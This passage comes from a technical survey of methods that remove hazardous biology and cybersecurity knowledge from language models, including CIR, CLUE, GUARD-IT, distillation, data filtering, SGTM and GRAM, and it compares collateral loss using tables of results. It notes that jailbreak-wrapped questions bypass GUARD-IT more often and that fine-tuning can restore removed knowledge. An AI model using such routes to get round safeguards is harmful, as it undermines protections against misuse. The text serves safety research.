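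Weighted sampling also partly offsets damage from the rest of the method. Under GRPO, the score on neighbouring knowledge was 71.9 before Xu and colleagues added two components that strengthen forgetting. Those components lowered it to 65.3, and weighted sampling raised it to 71.1. On two other models, the complete method usually caused much more forgetting than the method it builds on, but scores on neighbouring knowledge were 0.4 to 3.1 points lower.

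These tests used facts about entities such as Stephen King, which may be easier to separate than facts within a scientific field. A fact about another novelist doesn't contain the title of King's first novel, so training can reinforce one while removing the other, but a harmless paper on how influenza spreads may well explain half of a hazardous mechanism.

### Updates that avoid shared directions

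A method can try to remove the damaging part of each update before applying it, instead of repairing the damage with retain texts. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) first compares the updates for simple facts in a Llama model with 1 billion weights. The update that unlearns "The capital of France is Paris" had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid". Its similarity with the updates for more distant facts, such as what diamond contains, was around 0.08.

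Each update is made from two vectors, the incoming activations and the error signal. Both were similar across different facts, the activations more so. Most of what the model represents at that point is general, such as that the sentence is about a capital and that an answer comes next, so the update weakens this general part along with the fact.

CIR removes the general part from both vectors. It works on the feed-forward modules as follows:

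1. Run all the forget texts through the model and compute the error signals for the unlearning loss. Record the activation vector a and the error vector δ for each token at each module, without changing any weights.
2. Compute the mean of the recorded activations and their principal components, which are the directions along which they vary most around the mean. Do the same for the error vectors.
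3. Run the forget texts again. For each token, remove the part of a that lies along the mean direction m, scaled to length 1: a′ = a − (a · m) m
4. Remove the parts that lie along the first k principal components p₁ to p_k: a_pure = a′ − Σ (a′ · pᵢ) pᵢ
5. Treat δ in the same way to obtain δ_pure. Sondej and Yang used 24 components for activations and 36 for error vectors.
6. Change the module's weights by −η × δ_pure × a_pure, summed over tokens, where η is the step size. (The product is a table with one entry per weight.)
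7. If desired, take a training step on some retain texts.
8. After each full pass, recompute the means and components, because they drift as the model changes. Repeat from step 3 until the loss on Wikipedia text has risen by 0.1%.

Suppose the activations have two entries, the first for general virology and the second for one hazardous fact. A forget token has activations (3, 1) and a harmless token has (3, 0.2). If their error vectors are the same, an ordinary update affects the two in proportion to 3×3 + 1×1 = 10 and 3×3 + 1×0.2 = 9.2, so the harmless token is affected 92% as much as the forget token. Removing the first entry from the update reduces these values to 1 and 0.2, so the harmless token is affected only 20% as much. The effect on the forget token is also ten times smaller, so the method needs larger steps or more of them.

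CIR works best when it calculates the common directions from the forget texts alone, so it doesn't compare the hazardous domain with its neighbours. It assumes that whatever the forget texts have in common is irrelevant to the target. This is reasonable when the forget set contains many unrelated facts, but if every text described the same procedure, the procedure could be among the common directions and CIR would protect it. Sondej and Yang acknowledge a similar problem with removing tendencies such as deceptiveness, which involve representations common in ordinary text.

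Their unlearning loss also differs from RMU's. It is proportional to the dot product between a module's current and original outputs on the same forget text, with a minimum of zero. The module therefore only has to stop producing its old output, whereas RMU pushes activations towards a distant random vector.

CIR lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on WMDP questions while raising its loss on Wikipedia text by less than 0.1%. Under the same limit, neither of the two older methods tested lowered accuracy by more than 1 point. Sondej and Yang then let the older methods raise the loss by up to 3%, and trained every model further to try to restore the knowledge. After this training, CIR's remaining reduction in accuracy was 80 times as large as the best older method's on biology and 30 times as large on cybersecurity, mainly because the older methods kept almost no reduction.

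In a smaller test on cybersecurity, adding the projection steps to an existing unlearning loss lowered final accuracy by 13.5 points at the same limit on damage. Switching to the new loss lowered it by another 6.3 points. This is fairly good evidence that the projection itself helps.

This result is much weaker evidence that CIR can remove a whole domain. CIR's forget set, unlike RMU's, consisted of three short sentences for each WMDP question, which a language model wrote to state the answer. The final test covered 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions, and Sondej and Yang note that real protection would require removing orders of magnitude more facts. Loss on Wikipedia text is also a poor measure of knowledge of medical virology, which makes up a tiny part of that text.

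The short sentences may partly explain the low damage. Sondej and Yang found that leaving unnecessary text out of the forget set greatly reduced disruption, which supports the idea that harmless sentences in RMU's biology papers contribute to the loss in virology. A developer could leave out such text with any method, but writing short sentences to cover an entire field would take a lot of expert work.

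### Sorting components by what they do

*CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) restricts which parts of the model change. It first finds one *circuit* for the forget set and another for the retain set. A circuit is a small network of components that is enough to reproduce the model's answers. The method also determines whether each component needs all of its inputs (an AND gate) or any one of them (an OR gate).

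The method then writes both circuits as one logical formula in which the forget circuit must fail and the retain circuit must work. A solver tries to label every component "keep" or "change" so that the formula is satisfied. Components that must change, and can do so without harming the retain circuit, are forget neurons. Components that cannot be labelled consistently are conflict neurons, which both circuits need. CLUE trains the forget neurons on the forget loss alone for one epoch, then trains the conflict neurons on both losses for five epochs.

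Chen and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B, using one ordinary language task at a time as the retain set. They measured general ability as average accuracy on seven other benchmarks, which covered subjects such as school science and common-sense reasoning.

| Retain set | WMDP-Cyber accuracy | General ability after cyber removal | WMDP-Bio accuracy | General ability after biology removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
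| Original model | about 44% | 62.4% | 64.5% | 62.4% |
| Pronoun reference | 30.3% | 45.8% | 38.3% | 49.9% |
| Sentiment | 26.7% | 38.8% | 28.7% | 45.7% |
| Textual entailment | 25.6% | 43.6% | 41.4% | 49.1% |
| Logical operations | 27.6% | 43.4% | 38.8% | 45.6% |

The paper reports forgetting as 1 minus accuracy, but its starting value for cybersecurity, 0.445, is probably the accuracy itself, since Li and colleagues measured an accuracy of 44.0% for the same model.

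CLUE kept more general ability than the other localization methods in the comparison, but the model still lost 12 to 24 points. RMU lowered the same model's MMLU score by only 1 point. The benchmarks differ, but not enough to make CLUE's removal look precise.

The model did much better on the protected tasks. Its accuracy on pronoun reference rose from 72.9% to 99.2% after cyber knowledge was removed, because it was training on that task. Its other abilities declined. When Chen and colleagues protected more tasks at once, the model's general ability improved, but it forgot less of the knowledge they were trying to remove.

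The word "neuron" is also misleading, because the circuits consist of whole feed-forward modules and attention matrices. CLUE changed 55% to 58% of the weights, and nearly every feed-forward module contained conflicts. Before unlearning, about 44% of components were in conflict between cybersecurity and sentiment recognition. These subjects have little in common, so the figure probably reflects how coarse the components are rather than how much knowledge the subjects share.

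When Chen and colleagues replaced the conflict mask with one that covered every weight, general ability fell by another 5.3 points and accuracy on the protected task by 26.4, while forgetting barely changed. Restricting the training limits damage, but on this evidence it falls far short of separating neighbouring subjects.

### Changing activations while the model runs

Run-time methods leave the weights unchanged and alter the activations while the model answers. One version uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation vector as a combination of a few *features*, some of which correspond to recognizable topics. A developer can multiply the features for a forbidden topic by a negative number, which pushes the activations away from that topic. This spares neighbouring knowledge only if those features are inactive on harmless text. Suppressing a feature that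 responds to viruses in general, for example, could also impair harmless answers about viruses.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) presents GUARD-IT, a method that determines for each question whether to intervene. It groups the forget texts by topic in advance, using a small separate model that gives texts on similar subjects similar vectors. It also stores the main model's average activations for each group and for the retain set.

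When a question arrives, the small model compares it with each group. If no similarity reaches a threshold (0.55 in the main Llama experiments), the main model answers normally. Otherwise GUARD-IT averages the stored activations of the matching groups into a vector p. It then removes the part of p that lies along r, the average for the retain set:

v = p − (p · r / |r|²) r

Finally, it rescales v to a typical activation length, subtracts a fraction α of it from the activation vector h, and stretches the result back to the original length of h:

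h_new = (h − αv) × |h| / |h − αv|

For example, if h = (3, 4), the rescaled v is (0, 5) and α = 0.2, the subtraction gives (3, 3), which is about (3.5, 3.5) after scaling back to the original length of 5. The vector turns by about 8 degrees. Keeping its length constant avoids the disturbance to later layers that RMU relies on.

On Zephyr-7B, GUARD-IT lowered WMDP-Cyber accuracy from 43.10% to 26.47% and MMLU accuracy from 58.90% to 58.05%. In the same comparison, RMU lowered them to 28.20% and 57.50%. GUARD-IT did slightly better on both benchmarks, without any training.

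The MMLU average is again a poor measure of damage to adjacent knowledge. It fell by the equivalent of about 120 correct answers, and a complete loss of computer security would account for only 40 of them. GUARD-IT protects distant subjects because questions about them rarely trigger the intervention. When Turani and colleagues instead applied a single vector to every input, a 1-billion-weight model lost all measured utility. The method explicitly assumes that the small model can distinguish material to forget from material to retain, but a question about defending a network may look very similar to one about attacking it.

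The separation worked well on TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors. A utility score covering the retained authors and general knowledge stayed within 0.01 of its original value in all six Llama experiments. But authors have distinct names and biographies, so they are easier to tell apart than two kinds of virology.

Results on a second benchmark, MUSE, show that GUARD-IT can also remove too much. A model retrained without a set of news articles still scored 33.1 on questions about their content, presumably because other texts cover some of the same events. GUARD-IT scored 0.7. Measured against the retrained model, much of that difference is collateral loss, even though utility on the retained articles was almost exactly the same for both.

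GUARD-IT controls access to knowledge but leaves all of it in the weights, so anyone who has the weights or can remove the stored vectors can recover the original model. Even with the vectors in place, only 86% of TOFU's forget questions triggered the intervention, and the share fell to 74% when the researchers wrapped the questions in jailbreak prompts. The rest went to the unmodified model. The approach could still suit a developer that serves a model from its own computers.

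### Whether the knowledge is gone

Methods that change the weights can also leave the knowledge in place, and a method may spare medical virology because it removed very little. Low scores on the hazardous questions don't rule this out. Relearning, the recovery of removed knowledge through further training, gives a better indication, because fast recovery suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights.

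Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a 100-million-weight model on English and Korean, and a second model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two nearly matched. Judged by its outputs, this was close to an ideal removal, with no Korean left and no harm to English. But the altered model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. The same happened when they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

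Li and colleagues found a similar weakness when they fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget texts and its WMDP-Cyber score recovered. They ran this test with the first version of their method, but they draw the same conclusion about RMU. Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, also found that a small amount of fine-tuning undid much of RMU's effect on biology. Their variant held up better. It finds the attention heads most involved in hazardous text and disturbs them during unlearning, so that the removal has to work under many slightly different conditions.

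An earlier test by Li and colleagues had seemed to support the opposite conclusion. They trained simple classifiers to pick the correct WMDP answer from an RMU model's activations, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. But RMU makes the activations for hazardous text unusable from an early layer onwards, so such a classifier would fail even if the later weights were intact. Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU might obscure knowledge more than remove it, because it changes only three layers.

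Sondej and Yang found that durable removal tends to damage neighbouring knowledge less than removal that is later reversed. In 50 unlearning runs, they measured how much accuracy each had removed by the time its retain-set loss had risen by 0.1%. Later fine-tuning usually reversed only the forgetting that came after this point. Letting CIR continue until the rise reached 1% added little lasting forgetting.

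They suggest both effects have the same cause. An update that damages general biology knowledge makes hazardous answers less likely, because those answers depend on it. Training on other biology texts repairs that knowledge, and the hazardous answers return. This would explain why researchers in earlier work they cite could recover removed facts by training on entirely separate ones. It also fits the failed repair of knowledge holes, where harmless questions brought back harmful answers.

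If this is right, collateral loss is partly a sign of shallow removal, and a developer can reduce both at once. However, the evidence comes only from small sets of facts in one kind of experiment. Sondej and Yang also chose the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest at which the pattern held.

A narrow update can also be shallow because it misses the same fact in another form. In the capital-city example, the update for Paris had a similarity of 0.54 with the update for the same fact in German, but only 0.16 in Russian and 0.04 in Portuguese. These figures are for ordinary updates, and removing the common directions might reduce the overlap further. Tests of a method that looks precise in English should therefore include questions in other languages.

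Relearning tests also need a reference. A model that knows a lot of medical virology would presumably learn hazardous virology faster than one that knows none, even if it had never seen the hazardous material. Some relearning is therefore expected when neighbouring knowledge is spared, and the fair comparison is with a retrained model, as in the experiments on Korean and arithmetic. Further training may also improve a model's guessing on multiple-choice tests. In Sondej and Yang's experiment, the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the cybersecurity questions on which accuracy recovered, against 14% of the others, although this analysis covered fewer than 30 questions.

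### Distillation into a fresh model

The English-only experiment also suggested a remedy. When Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a model with random starting weights to reproduce the English-only model's predictions, it relearned Korean about as slowly as that model did. Training one model (the student) to imitate the output probabilities of another (the teacher) is called distillation. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so knowledge that remains in the teacher but doesn't affect those outputs has no direct way to reach the student.

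In practice there is no ideal teacher to imitate, so the researchers applied an ordinary unlearning method to the original model, then distilled the result into a fresh model of the same size using unlabelled pretraining text. This made relearning much slower for all three unlearning methods they tried, including RMU. In some cases the student relearned at nearly the same rate as a model that had never seen the forget data.

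Distillation does not restore neighbouring knowledge, because the student imitates the teacher's failures too. In the arithmetic experiment, where the skill to keep is very close to the target, the teacher answered 62% of addition and subtraction problems correctly after RMU, and 6.8% of multiplication and division problems. With a method that trains the model to be maximally uncertain on forget texts, the corresponding scores were 80% and 1.3%. The student taught by the RMU model also resisted relearning less well, which Lee and colleagues attribute to this worse starting point.

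Distillation could make collateral loss more permanent. If an unlearning method has only hidden some medical virology, the weights still contain it, and a little further training may restore it. A student model trained on teacher outputs that lack this knowledge would have to learn it from scratch, so it would make sense to measure and repair the damage before distilling.

The main cost is computing power, since the student has to learn nearly everything the teacher knows. To reduce it, the researchers proposed UNDO, which starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

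starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

With α = 0, the student is the unlearned model, and with α = β = 1 it starts from scratch. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, each weight keeps 40% of its value and receives a little noise. More damage makes the removal more durable, but the student needs more training to recover its general ability.

At its strongest setting, UNDO made models as resistant to relearning as retraining on perfectly filtered data did, with 60–80% of the computing power. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labelling all of it. These figures come from the small language and arithmetic models. Lee and colleagues report that UNDO also made removal more durable on WMDP.

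Even with a saving of 20–40%, the method costs most of what it would to pretrain a large model. It looks more attractive when a developer already plans to distill a large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run, because applying unlearning to the teacher first adds little cost. A developer that has to pay for most of a pretraining run anyway could instead use SGTM to keep the hazardous knowledge separate from the start.

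## Keeping the knowledge separate during training

Before training a model, a developer can remove hazardous texts from the training data, which is called data filtering. Training on perfectly filtered data would produce the retraining reference itself, with no collateral loss. Real filters also remove harmless documents, so the model lacks some knowledge it was supposed to have.

### How precise the filters are

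A filter's recall is the share of hazardous documents that it removes, and its precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. Low recall leaves hazardous knowledge in the training data, while low precision removes harmless knowledge from it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered and unfiltered text. Their simplest filter removes every document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178. A language model extracted these terms from the hazardous biology papers collected for WMDP. On a labelled test set of 10,809 hazardous and 19,521 harmless documents, the filter had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%, so it removed about 10,600 of the hazardous documents and 13,500 of the harmless ones.

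Precision on ordinary web text was probably lower still, because hazardous documents made up over a third of the test set and are much rarer on the web. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model label about 75,000 web documents that the list had flagged, and by their counts only about 11% were hazardous. The list removed 8.42% of all pretraining documents. If the same share of those were hazardous, the list removed about eight harmless documents for every hazardous one.

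A random sample of the terms includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and "interferon response". A textbook page on how vaccines produce lasting immunity could easily contain two of them, and a hospital would want a model to have this kind of knowledge.

To improve precision, the researchers added a second stage, in which a small language model scores each flagged document and the filter removes only those above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 removed 0.94% of pretraining documents. The researchers mostly used a threshold of 0.0105 because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Running both stages added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

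They tried the keyword list alone and the two-stage filter, both in the main part of pretraining and in a shorter final part that used more scientific text. The figures below are percentages of correct answers. For the second column of scores, the model rated each answer option without being shown the others.

| Main filter / final filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options rated separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
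|---|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Keywords / keywords | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keywords / two-stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Two-stage / two-stage | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Two-stage / keywords | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

Filtering removed at least 84% of above-chance accuracy when the model rated the options separately, but only 35% to 50% in the multiple-choice format. Some of the remaining multiple-choice accuracy may come from good guessing, although the researchers had already discarded 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

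Filtering seems to reduce general knowledge only slightly. MMLU scores fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points, and the average score on the four general tests rose in three of the four filtered models. But each row is a single training run. On one of the four tests, which asks for the last word of a passage, one filtered model beat the unfiltered model by 7 points for no obvious reason, so a difference of a point or two on MMLU could easily be chance.

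These results are weaker evidence about adjacent knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless biology with MMLU's high school and college biology questions. They left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP, which is a reasonable way to avoid counting intended losses as damage. But RMU also did little harm to college biology, and its worst losses were in virology, so the remaining questions could miss damage to adjacent knowledge. The claim that filtering caused no observed degradation applies to capabilities unrelated to the filtered text.

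In another experiment, the filtered models answered questions about hazardous papers well when the researchers supplied the abstracts. This makes filtering a weaker safeguard against misuse. It is also mild evidence that filtering had not destroyed the models' ability to read biology, though the researchers had designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology papers, more than ten times as much as models with the best post-training safeguards in the comparison.

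In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored pretraining documents with a small language model fine-tuned to recognise information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They removed the documents that scored above a threshold and pretrained a model on the rest. Its WMDP accuracy was 30.8%, against 33.7% for a model trained on unfiltered data. The filtered model did not perform significantly worse on MMLU, on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions taken separately, or on tests of prose, code and mathematics.

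This filter removed much less hazardous knowledge than RMU did. Accuracy fell by 2.9 points, a third of the unfiltered model's margin above chance, whereas RMU removed more than 80% of that margin from each of the 2024 models. Sparing harmless chemistry and biology is easier when two-thirds of the measured hazardous knowledge remains. The researchers also tried other thresholds and found that overly aggressive filtering mainly weakened the model in chemistry and biology, so the loss of adjacent knowledge returns as the filter becomes stricter.

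The Anthropic work also shows that a filter's test scores can be a poor predictor of its effect. The most accurate classifier that Chen and colleagues tested was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of what counted as harmful. When they used it to double-check the small model's decisions, the resulting filter slightly raised WMDP accuracy instead of lowering it. They suggest that the classifier test was unrepresentative because it used documents written for the purpose by language models. The same doubt applies to the precision and recall figures for any filter.

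### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering out whole documents means either losing an otherwise harmless textbook or keeping its one hazardous paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) avoid this problem by filtering individual tokens. They tried two versions. In one, the model reads the unwanted tokens as context but is never trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces those tokens, so the model never reads them either.

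Small passages matter because models learn from them. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up basic French because some of those documents quoted a sentence or two of it.

They tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping the adjacent knowledge of biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. To compare the two kinds of filter, they trained models with 521 million weights at many thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering consistently produced a lower loss on biology text than document filtering.

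At 1.8 billion weights, training with placeholders removed far more medical knowledge than document filtering did. An unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the model trained with placeholders, and about one-thirtieth to match the model trained on filtered documents. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable loss on MMLU's biology questions or its other non-medical subjects.

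This is the best result in these studies for separating two related fields. It also fits the earlier argument that harmless sentences in a forget set cause some of the collateral loss, because token filtering leaves most of those sentences in the training data. But Rathi and Radford count virology and anatomy as medicine, so they did not try to remove only part of virology. A classifier may learn the boundary between medicine and biology more easily than the boundary between treating a virus and enhancing one.

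### Reserving part of the network

If a filter misses some hazardous text, the model trains on it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) designed SGTM, which Wybitul and colleagues used to vary entanglement, to address this problem. The method, described in *Beyond Data Filtering*, keeps all the text and is meant to direct what the model learns from hazardous documents into a reserved part of the network, which is deleted after training.

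SGTM belongs to a family of methods known as gradient routing, in which the type of text determines which weights it can change. For a model of 254 million weights, the procedure is as follows:

1. In each layer, reserve one of the 32 attention heads (the parallel units that carry out the attention step) and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units for the domain to be removed.
2. Sort the training texts into three groups: those labelled as belonging to the domain, a random sample of the others, and everything else. The random sample was 10% of the other texts in the main experiment.
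3. For text labelled as belonging to the domain, run the whole model and compute the gradients as usual. Then set the gradients of all unreserved weights to zero, so that only the reserved weights change.
4. For text in the random sample, set the reserved weights to zero while the model makes its predictions. Only the unreserved weights change, and they learn to work without the reserved part.
5. For the remaining text, train normally and let all the weights change.
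6. After training, set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

Step 3 is the main difference from the original gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and others published in 2024. The original blocked the error signal at certain activations. This also changed the gradients of weights further back in the network, and some of the unreserved weights could still learn from the hazardous text. Blocking the weight updates does less harm to the rest of training and lets less hazardous knowledge into the unreserved weights.

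### Why missed text still ends up in the reserved part

The remaining text in step 5 will include some unlabelled hazardous passages, which can change any weight in the model. But most of what the model learns from them tends to go into the reserved weights, an effect researchers call absorption.

This probably happens because a weight's gradient is proportional to the activation coming into it. Labelled text has already trained the reserved units to respond to the domain, so they activate strongly on an unlabelled hazardous passage. If a reserved unit has an activation of 2 and an ordinary unit has 0.2, the same error signal changes the reserved unit's outgoing weights ten times as much. The reserved units also help predict the passage, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct.

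Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. They deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled and tested how much Spanish the model still knew after deletion. They then looked up how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same level, and defined

leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens / unlabelled Spanish tokens

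With 20% of the Spanish data unlabelled, a 64-million-weight model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 0.7%, which is 965,000 as a share of 144 million. Data filtering always has 100% leakage, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. This is encouraging, although all of these models are tiny.

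The evidence only partly confirms the mechanism. When Shilov and colleagues measured gradients on unlabelled text, the reserved weights received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English. The other weights, however, received updates of similar size from both languages, which is surprising if those weights learned so little Spanish. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size, but they did not test this.

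Spanish and English are also easy to tell apart because they share few words, whereas hazardous and medical virology share most of their vocabulary. Absorption depends on how similar a text is to the labelled domain, not on whether it is dangerous, so a harmless article on how influenza enters cells could strongly activate units reserved for bioweapons research. Some of what the model learned from that article would then go into the reserved weights, and the developer would delete it with them. Absorption protects against missing labels, but it may therefore increase the loss of adjacent knowledge.

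### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The Wikipedia experiment gives some idea of how large that loss could be. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from models trained on English Wikipedia, in a setup that Wybitul and colleagues later reused. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only articles labelled as biology, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on the adjacent subjects of medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps.

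To make the losses easier to interpret, the researchers converted them into a compute penalty. A 38% penalty means an ordinary model trained on all of Wikipedia would have reached the same loss with 38% less computing power. A negative penalty means it would have needed more.

| Method | Biology (to remove) | Adjacent subjects | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
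| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% or 6% |

The paper gives both figures for SGTM's loss of general knowledge. The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on general subjects because more text about culture, geography and history took the place of biology in their training. Choosing SGTM over the weak filter therefore reduces general knowledge by more than 6%.

SGTM removed the most biology, leaving knowledge equivalent to about 1% of the ordinary model's training, compared with 5% for the weak filter. But its penalty on the adjacent subjects was more than five times the weak filter's. Whether the extra removal justifies the larger penalty depends on how dangerous the last few per cent of the knowledge are.

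Shilov and colleagues nevertheless describe SGTM as having a better trade-off than either filter. They compared models throughout training and found that whenever a filtered model and an SGTM model had the same loss on adjacent or general subjects, the SGTM model was worse at biology. This comparison fairly shows that SGTM does more than make the model worse at everything. It is less relevant to a developer choosing between finished models, because it matches the final SGTM model with a filtered model that has not finished training.

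Part of the 38% is unavoidable, because articles on medicine contain a lot of biology and a model with no knowledge of biology would predict them less well. The weak filter's 7% underestimates this part, because its model could still learn biology from those medical articles. The collateral part of SGTM's penalty is therefore probably somewhat less than the 31-point difference between the two, but the experiment cannot measure how much less. The strict filter's 67% is easier to explain, because its model never read the articles on adjacent subjects.

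The relearning test favours SGTM more clearly. The researchers fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as the ordinary model had.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied to the ordinary model | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

By this measure, SGTM removed the biology about as deeply as leaving the articles out of training would have, and relearning took seven times as many tokens as after RMU. A model that is worse in general might also relearn more slowly, so the researchers repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at about the same general loss as SGTM. SGTM then matched the weak filter, though it recovered faster at first, which suggests that it had hidden some of the biology only shallowly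 and removed the rest more thoroughly.

A second experiment, on removing knowledge of the military and warfare, showed the same general pattern. All of this evidence comes from models hundreds of times smaller than current ones. Biology also makes up a far larger share of Wikipedia than weapons-related text would of a real training set. The models were too small for tests such as WMDP to give useful results, so the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. A 38% compute penalty could therefore mean a large or a small loss on a medical exam.

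### Modules for authorised users

Reserving weights for a domain also lets developers keep two versions of a model, one with the reserved part intact for trusted users and one without it for everyone else. Standard SGTM is not good at this. The Wikipedia model already had an 85% compute penalty on biology before the deletion, because labelled articles could change only a small part of the network.

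In a looser variant, Shilov and colleagues reserved four times as many feed-forward units and also let biology articles change some of the shared weights. The penalty before deletion fell to 30% on biology and was only 3% on adjacent subjects, while general subjects improved slightly. Deletion then raised the biology penalty to 88%, compared with 99% for the standard form. Sharing more weights between the two domains makes the full model more capable but the removal less complete.

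Other designs put restricted knowledge into separate modules that a developer can switch on for particular users. FlexOlmo (2025) is one example. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents another, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules).

GRAM adds several small feed-forward modules to each layer, one for each restricted domain, next to a large core module that is always on. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever modules are on:

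output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

Here h is the layer's input, and each m is 1 if the developer has switched that module on and 0 if not. For example, if the model has separate modules for virology and cybersecurity, the developer could give a hospital a version with only the virology module on and a network security firm a version with only the cybersecurity module on.

When the model trains on a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module run together. The module always learns from the batch, but the core and the other shared weights learn from it only with a probability that the developer sets. A higher probability makes the model better at virology, but it also leaves more virology knowledge in the core, where it remains when the module is off. On ordinary text, the core always learns, and the training program sometimes switches on a random module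 so that the core works equally well with or without it.

Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on synthetic children's stories, with four story topics as the restricted domains. They compared one GRAM model of 26 million weights with five models, each trained on filtered data. They report a compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss.

| Stories | GRAM | Separate filtered models |
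|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted topics | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Restricted topics, switched on | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| One restricted topic (deadlines), switched off | 0.61 | 0.65 |

On this test, GRAM's loss of general capability was equivalent to losing about 6% of the ordinary model's training, only 2 points more than with filtering. In another test, with between 4 and 20 restricted topics, the ratio for unrestricted stories was lower, at about 0.88, but it did not fall further as topics were added.

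With the topic of deadlines switched off, GRAM's ratio was 0.61, close to the 0.65 of a model that had never read a story about deadlines. GRAM therefore removed about as much as there was to remove. The filtered model presumably still scored this high because such stories use much the same words and plots as other stories.

The researchers then trained models of 800 million weights on web text, scientific papers and code, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rarely used programming language that stood in for a company's private code. According to their summary, the model did nearly as well on the core text as one trained on everything, and GRAM matched filtering on both the retained and the removed domains. When they labelled only part of the restricted text, GRAM removed the domains far better than filtering did, as expected if absorption occurs. GRAM's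 results stayed close to filtering's in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

Their relearning test was much milder than the one for SGTM. It used about 500,000 tokens per domain, and they acknowledge that an adversary with more data could recover part of the knowledge even from a filtered model.

The score on core text is an average over a very broad collection, so it could hide a loss in medical virology just as the MMLU average did. With GRAM, the loss also depends on whether a user has access to the virology module, which is trained on both harmless and hazardous biomedical literature on virology. A hospital with access regains medical virology knowledge along with whatever hazardous virology the module contains, while a student without access may lose some of both.

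An adapter is a simpler kind of module. The developer pretrains a base model on filtered text, freezes it, and then trains a small set of added weights on the restricted domain. With the adapter off, the model is identical to the filtered one, so any loss of general ability comes from the filter. The main doubt is whether a small adapter can hold as much as a model would learn in pretraining. In the experiments with 800 million weights it could, since GRAM did no better than adapters on the domains that were switched on. But adapters depend on the filter's labels, and GRAM removed the knowledge far better when those labels were incomplete.

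GRAM's main practical advantage is that it needs fewer pretraining runs. Producing five models with different permissions by filtering the data takes five runs, whereas GRAM takes one. A developer that wants only one model, with one domain removed, saves no runs with GRAM and could use a filter instead.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers that run their models on their own computers could also train on filtered text and give trusted users a version that can search a database of the restricted documents. The developer could add or withdraw a document without any training. The researchers' models successfully answered questions from a supplied abstract, which suggests that this could work for looking up facts. It is less clear that a model could use a complicated method well after reading about it only in a prompt.

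## Removing one laboratory technique while keeping research competence

Suppose an AI laboratory has found a better way to set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model's weights. Researchers usually lower the learning rate on a fixed schedule, but this laboratory's (fictional) rule lowers it based on gradients measured during the run. Every 500 steps, the training program splits a batch of text in half and calculates the gradient for each half. If the cosine similarity between the two gradients is below 0.2, the program multiplies the learning rate by 0.7. The laboratory wants a model that does not know this rule but can still do everything else a machine-learning researcher does.

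### The texts to forget and the texts to keep

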